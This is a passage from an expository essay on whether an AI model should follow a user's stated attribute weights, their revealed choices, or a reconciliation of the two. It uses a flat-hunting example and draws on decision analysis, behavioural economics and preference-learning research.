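Suppose the flat-hunter ranks flat B above flat A, and value rises in a straight line on every attribute. All the analyst learns is that

0.3 × rent weight + 0.5 × light weight > 0.5 × commute weight

Weights of 0.3 for commute, 0.2 for rent and 0.5 for light satisfy this. So do 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, which would suit someone who mainly wants a cheap flat. The user then adds flat C, which scores 0.4 on commute, 0.9 on rent and 0.3 on light, and ranks it last. The second set of weights would put C first, so the analyst can rule that set out. The first set still fits, as do many similar ones.

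Zhou and colleagues also try to infer which criteria the client used. Their method favours value functions that use fewer criteria and are closer to linear. It lists every set of criteria that can reproduce the client's rankings but could not if any criterion were removed. If a criterion appears in all of those sets, the client probably relied on it.

### What choices can include

Choices can reflect attributes that nobody thought to list. The bright flats this user chose may also have been on upper floors, away from the traffic, and the user may have chosen them for the quiet. No stated weight could record that, because the form had no line for noise. Captured weights for commute, rent and light would also be wrong, because the weight on light would include the appeal of quiet. The assistant might then recommend a bright flat on a main road.

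A neural reward model can benefit from attributes that aren't on the list of criteria because its input is the whole response. Choices can also help write the list. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, had a language model compare chosen and rejected responses, cite the passages that made the difference, and turn those differences into a short rubric. They kept a rubric only if a judge model using it picked the response originally labeled as chosen.

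Choices can also reveal interactions that an additive rule would miss. In another of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next because coffee would make them nervous in an important meeting. This person might say they prefer coffee if asked about drinks in general. Some versions of disaggregation add terms for criteria that are worth more or less together than apart. A neural network can learn such patterns without anyone specifying them, if it has enough comparisons.

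Choosing between real options also avoids the problem of ranges. With the earlier commutes and rents, someone deciding between flats A and B weighs 25 minutes of travel against €300 a month and a visible difference in light. They don't have to say how important "commute" is in general, or imagine the worst flat on the list.

Zhou and colleagues point out that stating weights requires people to understand both the model's parameters and their own preferences. People can make choices without being able to explain their preferences. The coffee drinker, for example, can choose well every morning without having formulated a rule about meetings.

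These are good reasons to think choices contain information that stated weights leave out, although some of that information is about the person's mistakes.

### Mistakes and temptation

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish *revealed preferences*, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same. Beshears and colleagues think this is fine for a child choosing chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they identify five conditions that make a gap more likely:

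- the person passively accepts a default
- the decision is complex
- the person has little experience of the consequences
- someone is marketing one of the options
- costs and benefits arrive at different times

Defaults can have very large effects. At four American companies, when employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan at that point. Taken at face value, these choices suggest that most employees didn't want to join when they had to sign up, but that nearly all did when they were enrolled automatically.

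A person can make opposite choices about the same option at different times. Beshears and colleagues imagine an investment that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, for someone who counts anything in the future at half its value. Well in advance, the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the person plans to make it. When the time comes, the effort counts in full and the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they don't. An analyst who wants to follow this person's choices has to decide which of the two to follow.

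*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how inferring what users want from their choices can mislead even a company that only wants them to be happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would disappear.

In their model, a user scrolls through a feed. After each item, there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. There is also a probability p that the user carries on by impulse, whether they want more or not. Items the user wants have an average value of v, and the time each one takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all,

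expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part they couldn't stop. A user whose expected benefit would be negative stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
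|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. If the content were any harder to stop, the user would quit altogether.

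This is a theoretical result about feeds, and someone comparing two finished responses is probably less tempted than someone scrolling. Raters have their own weaknesses, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, which a later section covers. The model also depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' explicit decision to treat the reflective preferences as the user's "actual" ones, and nothing in the scrolling itself shows that this is right.

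### Can the mistakes be modelled?

One reply is to learn from better choices. Beshears and colleagues suggest requiring people to make an active decision, or giving more weight to choices made after long experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The later behaviour is surely closer to what they want. An assistant could similarly give less weight to choices of flats that it had preselected, and more to choices made after a few years of renting. But experience doesn't always help. Beshears and colleagues also report that 70 per cent of American smokers say they want to quit, though most of them have presumably smoked for years.

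A more ambitious reply is that mistakes follow patterns, so an analyst can model them and work back to the preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's irrationality explicitly gave better estimates of their rewards than assuming perfect rationality. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that if people choose as its two-system model assumes, an analyst can recover their preference ordering from choices among two and three options, then predict their choices from longer lists.

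The difficulty is knowing which behaviour to count as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, errors included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The flat-hunter's bookings could equally well come from someone who wants light and chooses well, someone who wants a short commute but gets carried away at sunny viewings, or someone who hates light and reliably picks what they hate. All of these explanations can predict the same bookings, so observing more bookings won't show which is right.

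Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way, are simpler than the sensible one. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which observation cannot provide.

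Some of these assumptions are easy to accept in practice. Nobody would suggest that this user hates light, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But this agreement mostly rules out absurd explanations. The assistant needs to know whether the user wants a bright flat or judges flats poorly on sunny days, and the agreement doesn't settle that.

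*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model built on a wrong assumption can match behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The model's predictions may then fail when circumstances change.

An AI system can identify some user mistakes by intervening that it could not identify by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users who learn from the results of their choices. It proves that a user who misperceives results in a certain fixed way can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, so an observer who sees only actions can only guess which one they are watching. But under certain conditions, an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict one's beliefs, by making the user's chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user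 gives up on the option, while a biased one tends to stick with it. Few people would want an assistant to run this test on their housing choices, however. To detect distorted beliefs about results, the test also has to assume which results the user wants.

The modelling reply therefore works only with an assumption about what the person really wants. Beshears and colleagues acknowledge this in their own version, which combines a model of behaviour with "normative axioms" that determine which of the estimated preferences to respect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly says that AI training can produce useful behaviour without amounting to an analysis of people's welfare.

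An obvious source of the assumption is the person. Beshears and colleagues include people's own reports among their six sources of evidence about normative preferences, although they don't take them at face value. The flat-hunter who wrote "I always fall for bright rooms" has told the assistant which of their choices to distrust. The assistant can use that note and keep learning from their other choices, but it then no longer relies on choices alone.

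## The case for optimizing stated weights

Many decision analysts go further than the flat-hunter and distrust unaided choices in general. They developed their methods to help people who choose badly when options differ in many ways, so they don't treat those choices as the standard. On this view, an assistant should help the user work out what matters, record it as weights, and follow the weights even when the user usually chooses differently.

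Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) and Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards's *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986) did much to shape this approach. Keeney later developed a version called *value-focused thinking*. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney argues that people usually decide backwards, lining up options before asking what they want from them. Keeney thinks they should start with their values, meaning "principles for evaluating the desirability of any possible alternatives or consequences". For example, people who draw up air pollution standards tend to compare pollutant concentrations. If they first asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

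A flat-hunter who starts with the listings may judge flats by what the photographs show off, such as light. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote an earlier explanation of poor choices, that people may pursue objectives that would not seem the most critical to them "upon reflection". In Keeney's method, people do that reflection before they look at the options. The method also separates *fundamental objectives*, which matter in themselves, from *means objectives*, which matter only for what they lead to. If the user wants to live near a station only because it shortens the commute, the assistant should score the commute and leave the station out, because scoring both would count the same benefit twice.

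### Swing weighting, step by step

Swing weighting turns these values into numbers. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes a version in which each scale runs from the worst option on the list to the best. With only two flats left, the ends of each scale are flat A, which is closer to work, and flat B, which is cheaper and brighter.

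1. The assistant describes an imaginary flat that combines the worse level of everything: 40 minutes from work, €1,200 a month and flat A's light. It asks which one of the three the user would most like to improve to the better level. The user picks the commute.
2. That swing, from 40 minutes to 15, gets 100 points.
3. The user rates the other swings against it, giving 30 points to the lower rent and 17 to the better light.
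4. The assistant divides each number by the total, 147.

| Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Commute, from 40 minutes to 15 | 100 | 0.68 |
| Rent, from €1,200 to €900 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Light, from flat A's to flat B's | 17 | 0.12 |

Flat A is better only on commute, so it scores 0.68, and flat B scores 0.32. These weights express the same preferences as the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the user stated earlier. The numbers differ because the scales are now shorter.

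The assistant can also check whether the points are plausible. If saving €300 is worth 30 points, and each euro counts equally, a point is worth €10 a month. The user has therefore valued a commute 25 minutes shorter at €1,000 a month, which many people would want to reconsider. If the user says €500 is more realistic, the commute swing falls to 50 points, against 47 for rent and light together, and flat A barely wins. Flat B wins if the user values the shorter commute at less than €470.

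### When adding up is legitimate

An additive score needs certain conditions to hold. Smith and Dyer give three that are together sufficient for assessing attributes one at a time, as analysts usually do. The first section introduced two of them, mutual preferential independence and difference independence. The third, *difference consistency*, requires that if the user prefers flat A to flat B, moving to A from some worse flat counts as a bigger improvement than moving from that same flat to B. If difference consistency and mutual preferential independence hold, difference independence only has to hold for one attribute.

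Both difference conditions concern *strength of preference*, or how much better one option is than another. Some economists doubt that this means anything, because no choice reveals it. Smith and Dyer cite Mark Machina, who would answer a question about whether one improvement was bigger than another "by asking what it meant". In Dyer's experience, people are quite willing to make such comparisons. But someone who accepts only choices as evidence of preference has to reject a judgment that this method relies on. Asking what the user would pay for each improvement gives the comparison a more concrete meaning, but Smith and Dyer show that the usual way of doing this also assumes difference independence.

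The conditions can fail in ordinary cases. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, imagines a house buyer who would use extra space for parties if the house were cheap. If it were expensive, the buyer would have no money left for parties, and the space would only mean more cleaning. No fixed number of points can represent what space is worth to this buyer. Health economists handle the earlier case, in which better health is worth more over a longer life, by multiplying length and quality of life instead of adding them. Analysts can often repair a model by changing its formula or redefining its attributes, but only if they notice the problem.

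### What a stated policy can do

Stated weights can apply to options the user has never seen and to attributes that have never influenced their choices. If the flat-hunter now has a child starting school, their old bookings don't show how much the distance to a school matters, but the flat-hunter can say. Captured weights can also score new flats, but only on attributes that varied in the choices the analyst fitted.

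Knowing the user's values also helps the assistant find better options. In a later column for oil and gas engineers, *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney points out that the chosen alternative can't be better than the best one considered, and suggests asking what would improve performance on each objective in turn. To reduce commuting time, the assistant might look along a faster train line or ask whether the user could work from home twice a week. A model fitted to past bookings can rank the flats it is given, but it doesn't show why the user wants a shorter commute.

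People can also inspect stated weights and argue about them. In the government guidance's example of four policy options, weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent on four criteria put option A ahead of option C by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10, C wins by 83 to 82.5. Someone who prefers C can see that the result depends on the second criterion's weight and argue for raising it. With a neural reward model, they could see that A scored higher but would have no weight to dispute.

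Users can also take responsibility for weights they have stated. A user who has thought about the weights, seen what they imply in euros and confirmed them has given the assistant a policy they are prepared to defend, whereas making past bookings does not amount to approving a policy. This approval matters even more for a public body, which may have to explain its decision to people who lost out.

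But these arguments depend on someone looking at the result. Keeney says that a quantitative analysis provides insight and that only people can make decisions. Under the government guidance, the group should check whether the ranking matches its expectations before going further. An assistant that computes the scores and books the viewing by itself skips that check, so the decision analysts' case for stated weights doesn't fully apply to it.

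Carefully collected weights can also predict choices well. Netzer and Srinivasan's *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (2011) introduced a way of asking people how important each attribute was and tested it on digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14. The method predicted people's later choices substantially better than adaptive conjoint analysis, an established market research method that uses comparisons between product profiles. It also beat the traditional way of asking for importance, which suggests that how well stated weights predict choices depends partly on how people are asked.

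### When a model of a judge beats the judge

People don't always follow their own policies, as the changed answers in the kidney study showed. A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, and psychologists have found that this can make it more accurate than the person it is modeled on.

The classic demonstration is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then compared the ratings and the regression's predictions with those diagnoses. The regression was more accurate for 25 of the 29 psychologists. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the regressions and 0.28 for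 the psychologists. Even when Goldberg fitted the regressions to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

A standard decomposition explains how this can happen:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

equation's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a linear equation predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. C is the correlation between what each equation leaves unexplained, so it reflects any valid judgment that a weighted sum can't express. The equation for the judge's ratings behaves like a judge with an Rₛ of 1. In Goldberg's data, the averages were roughly G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Replacing the judge with that equation gains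 about 0.072 by removing inconsistency and loses about 0.046 of valid judgment, for a small net improvement.

Averaging can remove inconsistency too. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation fitted to that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. A formula may therefore lose its advantage if a developer can average many people's judgments of the same output.

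*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this kind, covering 52 tasks. It counted the models as more accurate in 42 tasks, though in several the difference rounds to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero.

These studies support following a rule instead of making each new judgment separately, but they don't show that stated weights are better than choices. The researchers inferred the weights from the judges' ratings instead of asking the judges to state them. Someone who wants AI systems to optimize choices could therefore cite the same studies as a reason to infer weights from people's choices and apply them consistently. If stated weights are badly wrong, applying them consistently repeats the mistake.

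Most of these tasks also had a correct answer that could be checked independently of the judge, such as a diagnosis or a share price, but which flat a user should prefer can't be checked that way. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks where the standard was itself somebody's judgment, such as faculty ratings of graduate students. The average gain in those four was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so they provide very little evidence about preferences.

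Goldberg also quotes a 1961 proposal that is closer to the case for stated weights. Yntema and Torgerson suggested that people and computers could cooperate better "if a man could tell the computers how he wanted decisions made", but their own experiment also used captured weights.

### Rubrics as stated weights

Rubric rewards do what Yntema and Torgerson proposed. Someone writes down how to judge a response, and the computer applies those instructions to every response during training. Xie and colleagues define the reward for a response as

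R = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

In one example, a user asks how to use a list of a software's components to tell whether a new installation differs from the current one. The rubric has two "hard" criteria with a weight of 3 each and four "soft" criteria with a weight of 1 each. One response describes a methodical comparison and uses the component list, which satisfies both hard criteria. It also meets three soft criteria but fails the fourth, which requires clearly labelled sections and a statement of limitations. Its reward is (3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/10, or 0.9. If it had failed one hard criterion instead, its reward would have been 0.7.

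As the earlier rubric example showed, minor merits can make up for a serious fault. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, limit this when training models to answer questions about images. Their rubrics give each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and a judge model awards no credit, half credit or full credit. If only the weights counted, three auxiliary points would cancel out one key failure. Yu and colleagues therefore require a response to earn full credit on essential criteria, with at most one half-credit exception, before they use it as a good example.

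One rubric-based method raised a model's average score on three tests from 81.14 to 82.69. Selecting training examples by whether the final answer was correct lowered it to 75.82. This suggests that a model can learn more from detailed criteria than from a check of the final answer, but the experiment didn't compare rubrics with people's holistic choices.

Xie and colleagues did collect some holistic judgments. They had people compare 100 pairs of responses, one from a model trained on rubric rewards and one from the same model before that training, without saying which was which. The judges preferred the trained model's response in 72 pairs and the original's in 6, and called the other 22 ties or were unsure. This was a fairly easy test for rubrics, though, because the judges belonged to the research team and could see the rubric's headings.

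### If people can't give good numbers

One objection is that people misuse numbers, because the biases described earlier affect swing weights as well as simpler ratings. A supporter of stated weights can reply by asking people for less precise weights.

With *rank-based weights*, people only put the swings in order. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, built a method on this idea. It uses *rank-order centroid* weights, the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With n attributes, the one ranked k gets

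wₖ = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

For three attributes, that gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Flat A would score 0.61 instead of 0.68, which is still higher than flat B's score. But a user who rated the swings 100, 90 and 80 would have the same ranking and should take flat B, because rent and light together would be worth 170 points, compared with 100 for the top-ranked attribute.

The simulation study *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) tested how much such losses matter. Rank-based weights usually came close to the true weights and did far better than equal weights. Weights from numerical ratios did better still when people's errors were small or moderate, and about as well as rank-based weights when errors were large. But the simulation assumed random, unbiased errors. Someone who ranks importance without looking at the ranges makes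 a systematic error, and asking for ranks instead of numbers doesn't correct it.

*Interval weights* let people give a range. Suppose the commute swing is worth 100 points, and the user puts rent between 20 and 40 and light between 10 and 25. Rent and light are worth at most 65 points together, so flat A wins whatever the exact numbers are. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, call this *dominance*. The assistant can recommend flat A without asking more questions.

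If the user's range for light were 10 to 70, neither flat would dominate. The assistant could ask another question, or apply a rule such as choosing the flat with the smallest maximum loss. The user could lose at most 10 points by taking flat A and up to 70 by taking flat B, so under this rule the assistant would choose A. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that different rules can lead to different choices, and that members of a group may push for whichever rule gives them their favourite. They suggest agreeing on the rule in advance.

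Intervals handle uncertainty about weights well, because they show when more precise weights would change the decision. They help less with bias, because the assistant can be confidently wrong if the true weight lies outside the interval.

### If the context changes

Fixed weights can't suit every situation. Even the two-flat example needed new weights when the scales became shorter, and a criterion that matters in a medical answer may be irrelevant in a poem. Supporters of stated weights can set them separately for each decision, as swing weighting already does.

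Keeney thinks organizations can reuse their value trade-offs across many decisions. Trade-offs can stay the same even when the weights change. In the flat-hunter's original answers, saving a minute of commuting is worth €40 a month on both sets of scales. An assistant could store that trade-off and recalculate the weights for each new shortlist. It would have to ask again if the trade-off changed, for example because the user started working on the train.

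In AI training, developers can write a separate rubric for each prompt. The science rubrics that Xie and colleagues used have 6 to 11 criteria, depending on the question. Yu and colleagues likewise used criteria written for each image and instruction instead of combining items from a standard list. They needed about 300,000 rubrics, so they had language models draft them.

A model-written rubric can miss what the user asked for. When Xie and colleagues checked 50 rubrics that a model had rewritten into a standard format, three had lost part of their core intent. One was for a browser game in the style of Rocket League, and the rewrite had no criterion for the game's core mechanics. Unless users see and approve such rubrics, they haven't stated the weights, and a high score doesn't mean the response follows a policy they would defend.

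## The case for treating both as evidence and reconciling them

One problem with relying on choices is that someone has to say which ones are mistakes, and the obvious person to ask is the chooser. Relying on stated weights, in turn, depends on someone checking the result against their own view of the options. People who want to reconcile the two accept both points and treat stated weights and holistic choices as evidence about what someone wants, without regarding either as final.

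Proponents of reconciling stated weights with holistic choices disagree about how to resolve conflicts between them. Some leave it to the person, who reviews the mismatch and changes the weights, the ranking or both. Others use a statistical model that combines the two kinds of evidence and estimates how reliable each is.

### Preferences that people build as they answer

The idea of leaving it to the person rests on constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) traces the concept of constructed preferences partly to *preference reversals*, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. Suppose one bet offers an 80 per cent chance of €10 and another a 10 per cent chance of €80. Both are worth €8 on average. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published experiments with bets like these in 1971, in which many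 people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, which means that choosing and pricing should put the bets in the same order. Slovic asks how anyone can define a preference, and in what sense it exists, if the two orders differ.

If the flat-hunter already has a complete ranking of flats in mind, their stated weights and their choices are both imperfect evidence of it, and an analyst can hope to recover it. But they may know only that they hate long train journeys, worry about money and like the sun, and may never have worked out how many euros a minute of commuting is worth. In that case, the exchange rate doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

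In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if measuring a preference helps to build it, some ways of building it are better than others, and they proposed a "building code" for preferences. An analyst who follows such a code judges an answer partly by how the person reached it, including whether they considered everything that mattered to them, knew the range of values on each criterion, and faced the trade-offs. A rushed booking can fall short of this standard, and so can a form filled in by someone who hasn't looked at any flats.

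### Knowing when to stop

A person who keeps revising needs a way to tell when to stop. Phillips (1984), in *A theory of requisite decision models*, calls a model *requisite* when its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem. The people with the problem build the model together with a decision analyst. If a result makes them uneasy, they develop the model further. They also do *sensitivity analysis*, varying the inputs to see what changes, and this often prompts new thoughts about the problem. They stop when no new intuitions arise.

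In the last section, flat A barely won when the user valued the shorter commute at €500 a month, and it would have lost below €470. Suppose this result makes the user uneasy, and they then remember that their employer is about to let everyone work from home on Fridays. With four commutes a week instead of five, the time saved is worth about €400 a month, so flat B wins. If the user tries a few other numbers and finds nothing else to object to, the model is requisite.

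The reconciled model may still be rough. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025) describes a company whose board had to choose between an old product and a new one. Its members disagreed about some of the figures, so the analyst tried their alternatives in the model. The old product came out ahead only if three of the figures changed together, and no member believed all three changes. The board approved the new product at that meeting without agreeing on every figure.

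So an assistant needs to find out whether any weights the user takes seriously would change the booking, but it doesn't need to find the user's exact weights.

### How people reconcile the two in practice

People who have never weighted anything tend to do it badly, so Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, designed a process that teaches them first. It has three steps:

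1. **Training.** The analyst gives the decision-maker a set of values and asks them to apply those values in tasks unrelated to the real decision. A flat-hunter might work out which laptop suits a student who would pay €20 for each extra hour of battery life.
2. **Practice.** The decision-maker uses the same techniques on a familiar decision of their own, such as where to go on holiday.
3. **Application.** They turn to the problem they came with.

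Anderson and Clemen tried the process with two managers of oyster habitat, aiming to remove the prominence effect, which makes people give too much weight to their most important attribute when they choose. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. The test shows that the process can work, but with only two participants it gives little evidence of how often it does.

*Structured decision making*, which planners often use for environmental problems, includes a comparison of weights and choices. Participants rank the options directly and weight the attributes separately. They then see where the two conflict and can revise either.

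The flat-hunter could do this with flats A, B and C, of which C is the cheap one. The user looks at the listings and ranks them B, A, C. The user's original stated weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) give A 0.67, C 0.54 and B 0.51, which puts the user's first choice last.

The assistant shows the user both rankings and asks what might explain the difference. Perhaps the user gave commute a weight of 0.6 without looking at how much the commutes differ, and a new round of swing weighting will correct the mistake. Or perhaps the user now thinks a beautiful photograph of flat B swayed them, in which case they can keep the weights and move B down.

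Or the list may lack a criterion. Suppose the user realizes that B is the only flat on a quiet street. They add quiet to the list, give it a weight of 0.25 and shrink the other weights in proportion:

| | Commute | Rent | Light | Quiet | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Flat C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
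| Weight | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.25 | | |

The scores now give the order B, A, C, which matches the user's ranking. The relative importance of commute, rent and light hasn't changed. An assistant that had fitted new weights to the ranking without asking the user could have made the mistake described earlier, attributing the appeal of quiet to light.

Working with several methods can also help a group to trust the result. *Building public confidence in energy planning* (Hobbs and Horn, 1996) describes a multimethod approach at BC Gas, a Canadian gas utility, to planning demand management, meaning programmes that change how much gas customers use. Energy companies often have to consult the people affected, both to explain the technical options and to ask for value judgments. Hobbs and Horn warn that the usual way of applying these methods can leave those people feeling manipulated. They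 might understandably feel that way if a planner runs one method and announces the winner. If they use two methods themselves, they can see where the answers differ and say which one they stand by.

### Does the procedure make the answer?

Critics of reconciliation can argue that if people construct preferences in response to questions, a long series of questions will lead them to construct some too. The flat-hunter's weights and ranking may end up agreeing only because the assistant kept pointing out conflicts between them.

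People also shift their preferences without help from an analyst. Simon et al. (2008) studied how preferences change as people make a decision. The changes were gone a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon et al. conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions.

This is a problem for an assistant that stores the reconciled weights and uses them all year. If the user raised the weight on quiet because they were already leaning towards flat B, the new weight may not last until the next search. It is less of a problem for the single decision about flats A, B and C, although a user who signs a lease may still be living with that choice after the weight has shifted back. Weights from a slow, deliberate procedure may last longer than the shifts that Simon et al. observed.

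Phillips's stopping rule has a related weakness. When people stop offering new intuitions, an observer can't tell whether the model is good enough or the people are tired, or reluctant to annoy the analyst by objecting again.

Supporters of reconciliation can partly answer this by saying that a user with no settled preference had nothing for the procedure to distort, and that any alternative would also have shaped the answer. A form does so by listing three criteria, and a property website does so with photographs. This argument justifies using some procedure but doesn't show which one to use. Anderson and Clemen's training step is designed to limit the procedure's influence on the answer, because people practise on values unrelated to their own decision.

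An assistant could test the result by having the user start from the ranking one day and from the weights on another, to see whether they reach the same answer. If they don't, the procedure is influencing the result too much. The assistant could also ask again after a week, before anyone signs anything. Neither check can prove that the answer is right, but if the answer changes in both, the assistant shouldn't save the user's weights as a standing policy.

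Reconciliation also takes time and attention that people may not want to give to choosing a flat, let alone a restaurant, and it assumes that people can resolve a conflict once they see it. A later section describes an experiment on food donation that tested which side people take when shown both answers.

### Combining the evidence in a model

The user has to do much less in the statistical version. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities whenever the user makes a choice.

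In the example of the two flats, the assistant considers only two possibilities, that the stated weights describe what the user wants or that the captured weights do. It gives the stated weights a probability of 0.7 and the captured weights 0.3, because the user typed in the stated weights on purpose. These starting probabilities, called the *prior*, already account for the user's old bookings, so the assistant mustn't count those bookings again.

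The assistant also needs a rule for how people choose. The logistic rule from the reward-model section will do, with a sensitivity of 5:

P(user picks B) = σ(5 × (score of B − score of A))

Under the stated weights, B is 0.16 behind, so the user would pick it with probability σ(−0.8), or 0.31. Under the captured weights B is 0.16 ahead, and the probability is 0.69. The user picks B. The new probability of the stated weights is

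(0.7 × 0.31) / (0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.69) = 0.51

If the user then makes a second choice just like the first, the probability falls to 0.32. To decide what to recommend, the assistant averages each flat's score over the two possibilities:

| | Probability of stated weights | Probability of captured weights | Flat with the higher average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new choice | 0.70 | 0.30 | A, by 0.064 |
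| After one pick of B | 0.51 | 0.49 | A, by 0.004 |
| After two picks of B | 0.32 | 0.68 | B, by 0.058 |

The assistant follows the instruction at first and abandons it after two choices that contradict it. Whether that is too fast depends on the sensitivity and the prior, which somebody had to pick. A single choice of B would lower the probability of the stated weights to 0.32 with a sensitivity of 10, but only to 0.63 with a sensitivity of 2. If the prior had been 0.9 instead of 0.7, the probability would be 0.65 after two choices, and the assistant would still recommend flat A.

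The calculation also treats the two choices as independent. If the user made both on the same sunny Saturday, the second adds much less evidence than the calculation implies.

A real system would consider many sets of weights instead of two. Otherwise it could never learn that the user mainly wants a cheap flat, because neither set gives price the most weight. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar system for rental listings. A language model interviews the user, and the system turns the interview into a prior over the weights. The user then compares listings, and each comparison updates the prior.

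*Inverse reward design* is a related approach from AI research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for developers who write down a reward function, a formula for what a system should pursue. The system treats the formula as evidence about what the developer wants. It assumes the formula works well in the situations the developer had in mind and stays uncertain about everything else. In their example, a developer rewards a robot for crossing dirt and avoiding grass, but never thinks about lava. When the robot later meets lava, it is uncertain whether lava is harmful, so it can go around it.

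The same caution applies to the flat-hunter's weights. The user wrote them while looking at flats that all had heating, so the weights don't include it. If an unheated flat comes up, a high score under those weights is poor evidence that the user wants to live there.

### A bias and a preference can leave the same record

The main objection to pooling is that the update can't separate preferences from biases. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and errors, and their result applies here too. The assistant in the example considered only users who choose in line with what they want, give or take some noise. It left out the user who really wants a short commute but is swayed by bright rooms at viewings, and so chooses as if light had a weight of 0.5.

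Suppose the assistant adds this third possibility and splits the 0.3 evenly between it and the captured weights. A dazzled user picks B exactly as often as a user who really wants light, so the two explanations always rise together:

| Explanation | Better flat for this user | Before | After two picks of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants what they stated and chooses accordingly | A | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Wants light and chooses accordingly | B | 0.15 | 0.34 |
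| Wants what they stated but is dazzled at viewings | A | 0.15 | 0.34 |

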